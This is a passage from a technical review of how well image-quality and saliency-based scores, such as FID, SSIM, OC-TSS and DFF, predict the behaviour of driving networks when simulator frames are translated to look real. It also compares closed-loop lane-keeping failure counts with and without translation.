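where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. With only one feature, the formula becomes $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If that feature averages 5 on photographs with a standard deviation of 2, and 4 on translated frames with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1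 = 2.

Kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same kind of features but compares pictures two at a time, with a function $k$ that measures how similar two feature lists are:

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,g)].$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two real pictures, and $g$ and $g'$ are two generated ones. The result is near zero when, on average, a real and a generated picture are as alike as two pictures from the same collection. *When Digital Twins Meet Large Language Models* (2025) notes that KID, unlike FID, has an unbiased estimate for small samples. This matters for lane keeping, where a paired test set may hold 200 pictures, while FID requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million distinct entries.

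The older Inception score (IS) uses no real pictures. It is high when the Inception network confidently assigns each generated picture to one class and the pictures together cover many classes. That variety has little to do with whether a road looks real.

These scores, like the basic adversarial loss, do not measure whether a translated frame shows the same scene as the original simulator frame. A translator that replaced every simulator frame with a random photograph of another road would have an FID near zero, and one that adds cars to empty roads can improve its FID if cars are more common in the real images than in the simulated frames.

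### Scores for pairs of images

If a photograph $x$ of the same scene exists, testers can compare it directly with the translated frame $z$. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences, and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the result on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}(1/\text{MSE}),$$

in decibels, and higher is better. If the only fault in a 256 by 256 frame is a missing car of 16 by 12 pixels, and erasing it changed those pixels by 0.3, the frame scores 36 decibels. A frame with every car in place but 0.05 too bright throughout scores 26.

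The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_z + c_1)(2\sigma_{xz} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_z^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_z^2 + c_2)}.$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{xz}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Slightly brightening the whole image lowers the score only a little, but shifting fine texture by a pixel or two can lower it a lot.

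A perceptual distance compares the responses $\phi_l$ of several layers of a pretrained recognition network:

$$d(x,z) = \sum_l w_l\, \lVert \phi_l(x) - \phi_l(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The best-known version, LPIPS, takes its weights from people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Lower is better.

Segmentation-based scores measure how much a segmentation network's labels for the translated frame differ from the labels of the source frame. The simulator can supply the source labels, so these scores don't require a photograph.

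### Six translators for each of two tasks

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested 13 existing scores of these kinds against the behaviour of two networks. They used YOLOv3, an object detector pretrained on everyday photographs, to detect vehicles in about 1,000 paired frames from KITTI and Virtual KITTI. They used DAVE-2, trained on 7,905 real frames from a small DonkeyCar, to predict steering for the 197 pairs aligned by hand, all from one 11-metre indoor track.

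For each task they trained a pix2pix for about 23 hours and a CycleGAN for about two and a half hours, and saved both at roughly 10%, 50% and 90% of the training time. This gave six translators per task, labelled C1 to C3 for CycleGAN and P1 to P3 for pix2pix.

CycleGAN translated the rendered frame itself, while pix2pix learned to generate a photograph from a map of labelled regions. For lane keeping, the map had only two classes, road and background, so it left out details such as rendered shadows and patches of odd asphalt. If such a detail had caused a failure, it would have been lost before pix2pix generated its image.

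Lambertenghi and Stocco measured behaviour in three ways, each time relative to the network's behaviour on the real frame:

- Prediction error, for DAVE-2, is the squared difference between its steering angle and the correct one. For YOLOv3 it combines missed vehicles, false detections and badly fitting boxes, all weighted by area, so missing a nearby car counts for more than missing a distant one.
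- Confidence, for YOLOv3, is the average certainty it reports for the vehicles it finds. DAVE-2 reports none, so the team switched off random parts of the network, repeated the prediction and measured how much the angle varied.
- Attention error compares a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output with the true position of the vehicles or the lane.

For vehicle detection, only C3, the most trained CycleGAN, produced prediction errors that were statistically indistinguishable from those on real frames. For lane keeping, C2, C3 and P2 all did, so a design that works for one task may fail for another. P2 was only halfway through training, but the more trained P3 did not match the errors on real frames. All six translators reduced the gap in prediction and attention errors for lane keeping. In neither task did any translator bring confidence closer to its real level than the plain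 simulator did.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim here than it sounds, because the team used a paired t-test, which tests only whether the average difference between two sets of errors is zero. A network can pass this test even if it steers badly on one bend in the photographs and on a different bend in the translated frames, so that none of its failures carry over.

### How well existing scores predicted behaviour

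The scores for whole collections gave these correlations with the three kinds of behaviour error:

| Task and behaviour measure | FID | KID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, prediction error | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Detection, confidence | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Detection, attention error | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Lane keeping, prediction error | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Lane keeping, confidence | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
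| Lane keeping, attention error | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Prediction error matters most in a failure test, and FID's correlation with it was 0.24 in one task and 0.64 in the other. FID's strongest correlation, 0.86, was with confidence in lane keeping, the measure that translation did not improve.

These correlations are very uncertain because each was computed from only six translators. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.71 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.24, and about −0.36 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.64. The data therefore can't show that FID works better for lane keeping than for detection, or that it predicts either error at all. The translators are also snapshots of only two training runs, so they are not six independent data points. A score that improved with training time would correlate with any behaviour that also improved with training time.

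Lambertenghi and Stocco list the Inception score's 0.41 correlation with prediction error for detection among their significant results, but neither of FID's correlations. Listing the 0.41 looks like a mistake, because KID's correlation for the same translators is higher, at 0.54, and is not listed. A high Inception score is also supposed to mean good images, so a positive correlation with error has the wrong sign, unless the study left the signs out.

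Correlations for image-pair scores are based on far more data, because they are calculated across the individual frames of one translator. In the next table, positive numbers mean that frames with better scores had smaller prediction errors, as they should. Each cell gives the range over three training stages.

| Score | Detection, CycleGAN | Detection, pix2pix | Lane keeping, CycleGAN | Lane keeping, pix2pix |
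|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.06 to 0.03 | −0.26 to −0.18 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| PSNR | −0.08 to 0.09 | −0.35 to −0.30 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Perceptual distance | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| General segmentation score | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |

PSNR was the best of these scores for lane keeping with CycleGAN and the worst for detection with pix2pix. In the pix2pix case, the frames that matched the photograph most closely, pixel by pixel, had the larger detection errors, so a tester who kept only frames with high PSNR would have kept the wrong ones. This may be because a car close to the camera fills much of the frame with smooth paint, which is easy to reproduce with little pixel error, while missing that car adds the most error to an area-weighted measure.

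### OC-TSS, a score for one class of object

Lambertenghi and Stocco then built a segmentation score for each task, which they call One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation (OC-TSS).

1. Take SegFormer, a segmentation network pretrained on Cityscapes street scenes, and train it further on labels that matter for the task. For detection these were vehicle, road, environment and sky. For lane keeping they were road, which included the lane lines, and background.
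2. Run it on the translated frame.
3. Keep one class, vehicle or road, and mark its pixels 1 and all others 0.
4. Compare this mask with the mask of the same class in the original frame. The size of the mismatch is the score, so lower is better.

Baresi and colleagues use a version in which 1 means identical masks, and discard translated frames that score below 0.9.

OC-TSS was the only score whose correlation with prediction error had the right sign for all six translators in both tasks. For detection, its correlations were 0.15 to 0.33 with CycleGAN and 0.49 to 0.57 with pix2pix. For lane keeping, they were 0.35 to 0.44 with CycleGAN and 0.31 to 0.42 with pix2pix. A version that compared all the classes had much weaker correlations for detection, from −0.09 to 0.26, probably because large regions such as sky and roadside outweigh the vehicles.

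### A shifted road, worked through

The following example uses invented numbers. It measures agreement between two masks by intersection over union, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. In a frame of 320 by 160 pixels, the road spans the lower 80 rows and widens from 20 pixels at the horizon to 180 at the bottom, covering 8,000 pixels. The translator then changes the frame in one of three ways.

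| Change in the translated frame | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole road moves 5 pixels right | 7,600 | 8,400 | 0.90 |
| Farthest 20 rows of road move 15 pixels right | 7,700 | 8,300 | 0.93 |
| Centre line disappears | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1.00 |

With a lens that covers 60 degrees, moving the whole road by 5 pixels is like turning the camera by one degree. Moving only the far end makes a straight road look like the start of a bend, which requires a different steering command. Yet the agreement is higher than when the whole road moves, because distant road covers few pixels. The missing centre line doesn't lower the agreement, because the mask counts paint as road.

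A threshold such as 0.9 is meaningful only alongside the exact formula for the score. In the first row, for example, 98.4% of all 51,200 pixels have the same label in both masks, because most of the frame is background in both.

OC-TSS measures whether the road or the vehicles have stayed in place, and FID measures whether the pictures look real as a set. Testers need images with both properties, so they need both scores. A translator that returned the simulator frame unchanged would have a nearly perfect OC-TSS, and one that returned random photographs would have a nearly perfect FID.

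### How much a correlation of 0.4 is worth

The highest correlation for OC-TSS, 0.57, corresponds to 32% of the variance in prediction error. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16%, and the lowest, 0.15, to 2%. If score and error were unrelated, a frame with a worse-than-median score would also have a worse-than-median error 50% of the time. If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of $r$ raises this to $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 69% for 0.57, 63% for 0.4 and 55% for 0.15.

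In detection, the correlation fell from 0.33 for C1 to 0.15 for C3. C3 was the only translator whose prediction errors matched reality, so the correlation was lowest where a tester would want to rely on it. Once the crude faults are gone, the remaining errors evidently have causes other than the outline of the vehicles. Lane keeping did not show this decline.

Part of the detection result may also reflect how much of the frame vehicles occupy. When nearby vehicles fill more of the frame, both the mask mismatch and the area-weighted detection error can be larger. The two would then rise together even if translation faults did not cause the detection errors. Comparing frames with similar vehicle areas would help test this explanation, but the study does not report such a comparison.

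The study also has no closed-loop runs, a gap that Lambertenghi and colleagues later named as a general weakness of work on translated sensor images. A score that predicts single-frame error may therefore not predict out-of-bounds events.

### Newer networks and diffusion translators

In *Data Quality Matters*, Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025) found that LPIPS and FID correlate strongly with task performance, whereas *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), which proposes comparing the image regions that decide a network's output, treats it as established that they correlate poorly. Steinhauser and colleagues altered 2,126 KITTI frames in ten ways: JPEG compression at five strengths, compression by a generative network at three, and replacement by the matching frames of Virtual KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. They compared the output of a detector, YOLO11m, and a segmentation network, Mask2Former,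 on the altered frames with the same networks' output on the originals. LPIPS correlated with detection accuracy at −0.74 and with segmentation overlap at −0.87, and FID at −0.69 and −0.75. Negative correlations are expected because both scores measure distance, and a lower distance should go with higher accuracy.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Steinhauser and colleagues pooled all ten alterations, from mild compression to severe compression that leaves visible blocks, whereas Lambertenghi and Stocco correlated frames within one translator. Pooling alone can produce a high correlation. For example, if differences between alterations account for 80% of the variance in both the score and the accuracy, and the average score and accuracy are perfectly correlated across alterations, then a correlation of only 0.2 within each alteration gives a pooled correlation of 0.8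 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. None of the ten alterations was a sim-to-real translation. Steinhauser and colleagues' result therefore supports using LPIPS to detect badly damaged images, but gives little help in choosing between two decent translators.

Their definition of a valid image suits failure testing well because it requires the network to make the same mistakes on the altered image as on the original. For example, a detector that mistakes a bush for a car in the original must do so again in the altered image. Every alteration they tried was invalid by this standard, including the mildest compression.

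Figures from Safaei and colleagues show the difference between finding broken generators and ranking working ones. They retrained ten diffusion generators to redraw KITTI scenes in the style of Virtual KITTI, and three visibly failed. SSIM measured how close the generated frame was to the Virtual KITTI frame, while agreement measured whether a driving network gave the same output on the generated frame as on the real one. The correlations below are calculated from the averages they published for each generator.

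| Correlation of SSIM with agreement on | All ten generators | Without the three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Drivable area | −0.66 | −0.69 |

For steering, SSIM appears to be an excellent predictor only when the failed generators are included. When they are excluded, the relationship is negative across the seven remaining points, which are too few to show that the trend is real but give no reason to pick the generator with the highest SSIM. For drivable area, the generator with the best SSIM (0.59) had the lowest agreement with the real frames (0.38), and one of the visibly failed generators had the highest agreement (0.58). The choice of reference image partly explains this, because an image that closely matches the simulator's style can, for that reason, lead the network to a different output than the photograph does.

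*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a sim-to-real diffusion translator. The researchers rebuilt recorded drives in two Korean districts inside a detailed simulator, translated the renderings, and ran three detectors trained on real images. FID fell 87%, from 101.3 for the plain rendering to 12.7 for the best translator.

| Detector | Accuracy on real frames | Plain rendering | Translated | Share of the gap closed |
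|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 | 26% |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 | 27% |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 | 15% |

Translation could not have closed the whole gap, because the simulated vehicles were not exactly where the real ones had been. Their outlines in the image overlapped the real ones by only about 60%. But the size of the FID improvement does not indicate how much detection improved.

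The same study compared ways of feeding the rendered frame into the diffusion model. A version based on SDEdit kept the road layout but also much of the simulator's look, and had an FID of 57.2. A version with a lightweight adapter had a far better FID, 22.1, but in the example pictures it lost thin structures such as lane markings. The adapter also scored better on LPIPS and PSNR, while SDEdit scored better only on SSIM. A tester choosing between these two by FID for a lane-keeping test would therefore have picked the one that loses lane markings. The team adopted a third version, which uses ControlNet branches and beat both on all four scores, with an FID of 13.5 before further training.

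For pedestrians, *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) measures the share of body joints that a video translator leaves near the position the simulator specified, a score closer in spirit to OC-TSS. As real video replaced simulated video in training, the translated pedestrians looked more real (KID improved from 125.6 to 99.6 and then 94.0) but matched the simulated ones less (the share of correctly placed joints for nearby pedestrians fell from 0.805 to 0.742 and then 0.688). Across nine versions of the translator, the joint score correlated strongly with how useful the images were for training a detector (a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.86, depending on the accuracy measure). This supports using task-specific scores, at least for images meant for training.

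Studies of other kinds of generated images have found similar results. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that people overwhelmingly judged one method's fog more realistic, but that it did not significantly improve the detector. In *Beyond Pixel Similarity* (2026), a study of artificial sonar images, the generators ranked differently when they were evaluated with a detector instead of by image similarity.

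Testers who have paired photographs can avoid the problem by running the driving software on both images and comparing its behaviour. *SaLF* (2025), which describes a renderer for camera and laser-scanner data, does this on 187 highway sequences. It checks whether the software detects the same objects in real and simulated data, forecasts the same movements, and plans a path that ends in the same place after five seconds. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports PSNR, LPIPS, FID and KID for its reconstructed scenes and checks driving behaviour separately. Frames from a search for failures rarely have matching photographs, so testers have only FID, KID and segmentation scores to use.

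## Whether the network relies on the same parts of the image

A matching photograph lets testers check whether the network's outputs agree, but not whether those outputs depend on the same parts of the image. Failures can also match by coincidence. Suppose a steering network veers left in a rendered frame because it follows the edge of a hard shadow. The translator softens the shadow but adds a faint kerb, and the network veers left again because it follows the kerb. The car leaves the lane on the same side of the same bend, so the run counts as a kept failure even though the two errors have different causes. A real road with neither the hard shadow nor the kerb might cause no failure.

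Correct outputs can coincide in the same way. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* collects cases from many fields in which networks use unintended cues, such as background texture or the properties of a hospital's scanner. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) shows that NVIDIA's driving network, PilotNet, responds to lane markings and road edges but also to bushes beside the road. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examines a model that scores possible paths. Internal features that respond to a car close ahead also affected the model's score for obeying traffic lights. A car close ahead often indicates a junction, but a simulated scene can easily contain the car without a traffic light.

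### Measuring which pixels matter

*SIM2REALVIZ* (Jaunet, Bono and colleagues, 2021) presented a tool that shows heatmaps of a robot's localisation network on matched simulated and real images, so that a person can look for differences. *Quantifying Fidelity* turned this comparison into a number, Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF). Safaei and colleagues later tested a revised version on ten image generators. The revised version works as follows for an image $x$ and a network with fixed weights.

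1. Reduce the network's output to one number, $s(x)$. For steering this is the steering value. For a network that marks road or lane pixels, it is the average probability the network gives them.
2. Set a target $s^*$ that is 0.1 away from the current output.
3. Search for an altered image $x'$ that reaches the target with as little change as possible, by minimising
$$J(x') = \big(s(x') - s^*\big)^2 + w\,\mathrm{mean}\,|x' - x| + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x').$$
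The second term penalises large changes. The third, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. The search takes 80 steps for steering and 60 for the other networks.
4. Among the steps that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, keep the one with the smallest change. If no step gets that far, keep the one that shifts the output most.
5. Average the size of the change over the three colour channels to get the evidence map:
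$$M(x) = \tfrac13 \sum_{c=1}^{3} |x'_c - x_c|.$$
6. Average the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, written $\tilde M$, and compare the real image $x_r$ with the synthetic one $x_s$:
$$\mathrm{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(\tilde M(x_r)_p - \tilde M(x_s)_p\big)^2.$$

Despite its name, DFF is a distance, and zero means identical maps.

The map shows where the image would have to change to shift the output, which is not quite the same as showing which parts produced the output. A network that depends more heavily on a patch can also have a fainter map there, because a smaller change in the patch is enough to shift the output. For example, if the output rises by 2 for each unit of brightness in the patch, shifting it by 0.1 takes a brightness change of 0.05, but if it rises by only 1, the change has to be 0.1.

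DFF combines differences in location with differences in overall size. In the tests by Safaei and colleagues, differences in size dominated for the network that marks drivable road, while differences in location dominated for the other two. A high DFF alone therefore does not prove that the network is using a different part of the scene. The grid is also coarse, with each cell covering about 78 by 24 pixels of a KITTI frame, so the network could switch from relying on a lane line to relying on a tar seam next to it without changing DFF.

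### Averaging over road, sky and buildings

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, added a version that says which kinds of object gained or lost importance. A segmentation network gives each grid cell a class $k$, such as road or sky. The importance of a class is the average evidence over its $n_k$ cells, or zero if the class is absent:

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{p\,\in\,k} \tilde M(x)_p, \qquad \text{C-DFF} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(c_k(x_r) - c_k(x_s)\big)^2 .$$

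The next example uses invented numbers, three classes and a grid of only 16 cells.

| Class | Cells | Total evidence, real | Average, real | Total evidence, synthetic | Average, synthetic | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Sky | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
| Building | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

C-DFF is $(0.03^2 + 0.04^2 + 0^2)/3 \approx 0.0008$. It is above zero because the road matters less in the synthetic frame and the sky matters more, as the last column shows. The method uses the 19 Cityscapes classes. If the other 16 were absent from the image, the same shifts would give 0.00013, because the sum would be divided by 19 instead of 3. C-DFF values are therefore comparable only when they are computed over the same set of classes.

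C-DFF can stay at zero when evidence moves from the left edge of the road surface to the right edge, because both edges belong to the Cityscapes road class. It also cannot distinguish lane paint from shadows on the asphalt, because both belong to that class too.

*C-DFF* reports shifts in what the networks rely on between KITTI photographs and untranslated Virtual KITTI renderings. Terrain, walls and sky mattered more for steering in the renderings, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings mattered less. These steering results are shaky because, in a check on 50 rendered frames, the median search ended 0.40 away from its target, five times the tolerance of 0.08. For the drivable-area and lane-line networks, the median miss was below 0.01.

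### Ten generators and three networks

Safaei and colleagues retrained ten generators, which all take a label map of a Virtual KITTI frame as input through ControlNet. The baseline was trained only to reconstruct the matching rendering. Three others were also rewarded for matching a network's output on the real photograph, three for a low DFF and three for a low C-DFF. In each group of three, one generator was tuned to each of three fixed networks: a steering network and the drivable-area and lane-line parts of YOLOP, a driving network with several outputs.

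The generators imitate a simulator, so the benchmark does not test a sim-to-real translator.

For each of ten generators, the main test used 96 pairs of KITTI photographs and generated frames with matching geometry, from three scenes, giving 960 comparisons per network. A further 60 pairs came from two scenes that the generators had not trained on. If the network usually relied on the same parts of both images when its outputs matched, the rank correlations between output agreement and DFF would be clearly negative. The table gives the correlations with DFF, with 95% intervals for the main pairs. SSIM again compares the generated frame with its target rendering.

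| Network | Output agreement, main pairs | Output agreement, held-out pairs | SSIM, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Output agreement barely predicts DFF, and for steering the main correlation has the wrong sign. Appearance is not a much better predictor, except for drivable area. Perceptual distance and differences in the network's internal features are also weak predictors, with correlations no larger than 0.22.

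One explanation is that matching outputs often come from different parts of the image. Another is that DFF is too unreliable to correlate with anything. To check, Safaei and colleagues recomputed the distances for the held-out pairs with a simpler method, which maps how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The two methods ranked the pairs similarly for drivable area (a correlation of 0.87), but their rankings barely agreed for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). For the steering and lane-line networks, a near-zero correlation between DFF distance and output agreement would be unsurprising whether or not matching outputs came from the same parts of the image. The drivable-area result is better evidence that they can come from different parts, although DFF there mostly reflects the size of the change and not its location.

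The outputs in this benchmark also seldom matched well. On scales where 1 is perfect, average agreement was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines. Safaei and colleagues classed a comparison as a hidden mismatch if the frame ranked high on SSIM and output agreement combined but also had a large evidence distance. Because these ranks are relative, a high-ranking frame can still have poor output agreement, as in their illustrated lane-line case, which scored only 0.20. The rule found 426 hidden mismatches among 2,880 comparisons. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 389 would occur by chance, so the count is weak evidence that high-ranking frames are especially prone to large evidence distances.

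The benchmark results also do not support the worry about sky texture. Poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation were less important in the generated frames, on average across the pairs. Sky and buildings seemed to become more important, but the uncertainty intervals for those increases included zero.

### A network with a known wrong reason

To test whether DFF responds when networks rely on different evidence, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch added in the top left corner. For one copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct steering and the road was uninformative, while for the other the patch was uninformative, so that copy had to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, the team set the patch to encode the original network's prediction. Both copies then agreed equally well with the original (0.66), one by using the patch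 and the other by using the road.

DFF distinguished the copy that used the patch from the copy that used the road. The average distance from the original network was 0.00049 for the patch copy and 0.00023 for the road copy. The patch copy's map also had 3.5 times as much evidence on the patch as expected by chance, compared with 0.7 times for the road copy's map.

The control also shows how noisy the maps are. The patch covers 4.9% of the frame, so at 3.5 times chance it held only about 17% of the evidence. The other 83% fell outside the patch, even though this copy barely used the rest of the picture. A tester who did not know about the patch might have trouble finding it in a single map.

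The team also replaced the steering network's learned weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this kind of test because some explanation methods produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on a network. The new map's rank correlation with the original was 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The map therefore depends on what the network learned, but part of its pattern comes from the picture alone.

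The planted-patch control compares two networks on the same image, rather than one network on two images as a translation test does. Safaei and colleagues also tried planting misleading cues in synthetic images, which is closer to what a translator might do, and found no significant response in DFF or C-DFF. They attribute this to the simplified method they used to plant the cues. Until someone repeats the experiment with the full search, it is uncertain how well DFF detects a false cue added by a translator.

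### Training generators to preserve the evidence

If DFF measures something a test needs, a natural next step is to train translators to lower it. *Quantifying Fidelity* reported some success with a small network that adjusted a generator's settings, such as guidance strength and contrast. DFF fell on held-out frames for all three networks, and output agreement improved.

The later benchmark did not reproduce this. None of the nine specially trained generators had a significantly lower evidence distance than the baseline. Only the three tuned to the steering network visibly failed, and the one among them trained for a low DFF had a higher average (0.00034) than the baseline (0.00024). With 96 pairs, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Safaei and colleagues retrained the whole ControlNet instead of adjusting a few settings and also changed the evaluation, so the cause of the different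 result is unclear. To save time, training also used a shorter search with a different target from the final evaluation, which may have rewarded the wrong thing.

### How far to trust the maps

Explanation maps depend on choices unrelated to the scene. *SAM* (2020) found that changing a single setting can radically alter the maps from many methods. Safaei and colleagues restarted their search from slightly different images on six frames and got similar maps each time, so random variation between runs seems limited. The choice of method matters much more, as the disagreement over steering and lane lines shows.

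Changes to the whole image are a particular problem for translation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on known false cues and tested whether explanation methods would expose them. The methods did badly when the user did not know what to look for, especially with cues such as background blur, and some methods flagged cues the network did not use. Motzkus and Bernhard also note that heatmaps are poor at showing the effect of hue, lighting or weather. Translators change these properties, and if a network reacts to a new overall tint, its heatmap may not make the cause obvious.

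*Quantifying Fidelity* and *C-DFF* set descriptive pass thresholds for DFF and C-DFF, at the 90th or 95th percentile of the distances between real and synthetic images in a set of calibration scenes. By definition, 90% or 95% of those pairs pass, however much the evidence differs between the two images. When 97% of new drivable-area pairs passed the lower threshold, this showed that they resembled the calibration pairs, but not that the network used the right evidence in either set. *Quantifying Fidelity* mentions a better reference, the distance between matched real images, which would show how much the evidence varies when both images are real.

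All of these experiments also use single frames, and a part of the image that looks unimportant in one frame can matter over a whole drive. In *Feature Analysis and Selection for Training an End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Controller*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a network on frames from a racing game with the sky covered. Its steering errors on complete frames were small, about a tenth of those of a network trained with the road covered. But it drove off one of five tracks after 331 seconds, whereas a network trained on complete frames finished that track. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies of the reality gap reported more than one of four kinds of measure (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Even those 61 studies did not establish which visual differences change the result of a test.

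### Checking one translated counterexample

For a single counterexample, testers usually have no photograph, but they have the rendered frame and its translation, which show the same scene from the same viewpoint. Comparing the evidence maps of these two frames would test whether the same part of the picture drives the error before and after translation. The same-cause grade of failure preservation requires this evidence.

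The original and translated frames should come from the same run. If testers rerun the scenario with the translator in the loop, the car soon takes a different path and the frames stop matching. They can instead translate the stored frames from the original failing run, starting a second or two before the car leaves its lane. Two seconds of driving at 20 frames per second would need 80 maps, one for each of the 40 original frames and one for each translation. A map takes about one second to compute on a data-centre processor, so all 80 would take less than a minute and a half.

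The search also needs to target the command that would have kept the car in its lane, which shows what small change to the picture would have corrected the error. Shifting the output by 0.1 only shows what the network is sensitive to in general. To judge whether the resulting distance is large, testers can use the same translator to compute the same distance for frames from runs that passed.

There is not yet enough evidence to trust such a result. The benchmark by Safaei and colleagues compared outputs with each other and not with a correct answer, so it is not known whether a low DFF means that failures have the same cause. They recommend the measure for screening large sets of images, not for precise scores, and a noisy measure is least reliable on a single counterexample. Even if the distance between the rendered and translated frames were low, the cause might not exist on a real road,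 since both frames could contain the same unrealistic shadow. For scenes with no real counterpart, *Quantifying Fidelity* suggests checking that the evidence stays within an acceptable range, but nobody has established such a range for failures.

The maps are therefore most useful for suggesting which parts of the image to test. If both maps highlight the shadow, testers can remove it from both frames and see whether the steering recovers, using a control patch as in the glare example. If the steering recovers in the rendered frame but not in the translated one, something else is causing the error after translation.

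## How translation changes the number of failures in closed-loop tests

Two studies used image translators in closed-loop tests of lane-keeping networks and got opposite results. Amini and Nejati found up to 40% fewer out-of-bounds events with translation. Baresi and colleagues counted 600 failures with translation and 31 in the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions.

The results are compatible because one study translated frames towards images familiar to its networks, while the other translated them away from such images. In both studies the familiar images came from the Udacity simulator. Amini and Nejati tested their networks in a different simulator, BeamNG, and translated its frames to look more like Udacity images. Baresi and colleagues tested theirs in the Udacity simulator and translated its frames into new conditions, such as night and dust storms.

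### Towards the training images: 100 BeamNG roads

Amini and Nejati generated 100 two-lane rural roads from random waypoints, with green surroundings and no traffic. Four networks drove each road at 30 km/h, once with untranslated frames and once with each of three translators. The table gives the average number of out-of-bounds events per road.

| Network | No translator | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
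|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 2.10 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 |
| Chauffeur | 2.47 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| DAVE-2 | 1.74 | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.11 |
| Epoch | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| Total over 400 drives | 822 | 574 | 686 | 847 |

SAEVAE, the pair of autoencoders that Amini and Nejati designed, reduced the total number of failures by 30%. CycleGAN reduced it by 17%, while style transfer raised it by 3%. The paper's summary says that translation reduced failures by up to 80%, but that figure seems to come from a different measure, the car's average distance from the lane edge, which rose by about 80% for Autumn, from 1.18 to 2.13.

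The translators ranked in the same order on stored frames. SAEVAE closed 57% of the gap in steering error between BeamNG and Udacity images, and CycleGAN closed 19%. Style transfer closed none of it, even though Amini and Nejati had tried several style images and kept the one with the lowest error on the BeamNG test images.

The averages don't show how uneven the improvement was. Epoch's average fell by 28% with SAEVAE, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a randomly chosen translated drive was about as likely to have more events than a plain drive as to have fewer. The lower average therefore probably came from a few roads with many events. Chauffeur's average fell most, but a translated drive still had a 43% chance of having more events than a plain one, with ties split evenly.

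Averages also can't show which failures the translator kept, removed or added. Failures on the BeamNG roads could drop by 30% even if translation added many new ones. Each combination of road, network and translator had only one drive, so the results mix the effect of translation with chance variation between runs.

### More "faults" but fewer failures

Amini and Nejati also used neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test images activate, to check whether translation makes the images less demanding. Coverage barely changed with SAEVAE and changed by at most 9 percentage points with the other translators.

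A second measure, surprise adequacy, is the share of test images that produce internal responses in the network unusually far from its responses to the training images. For DAVE-2, CycleGAN cut this share by 96 percentage points, but the car left its lane about as often as before (1.76 times per road, compared with 1.74). SAEVAE left the share unchanged but reduced lane departures to 1.31 per road. Making images more familiar to the network, at least by this measure, is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for better driving.

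The third measure is meant to estimate how many faults a set of images can reveal. It groups the network's internal responses into clusters, on the assumption that failing images in the same cluster share a fault.

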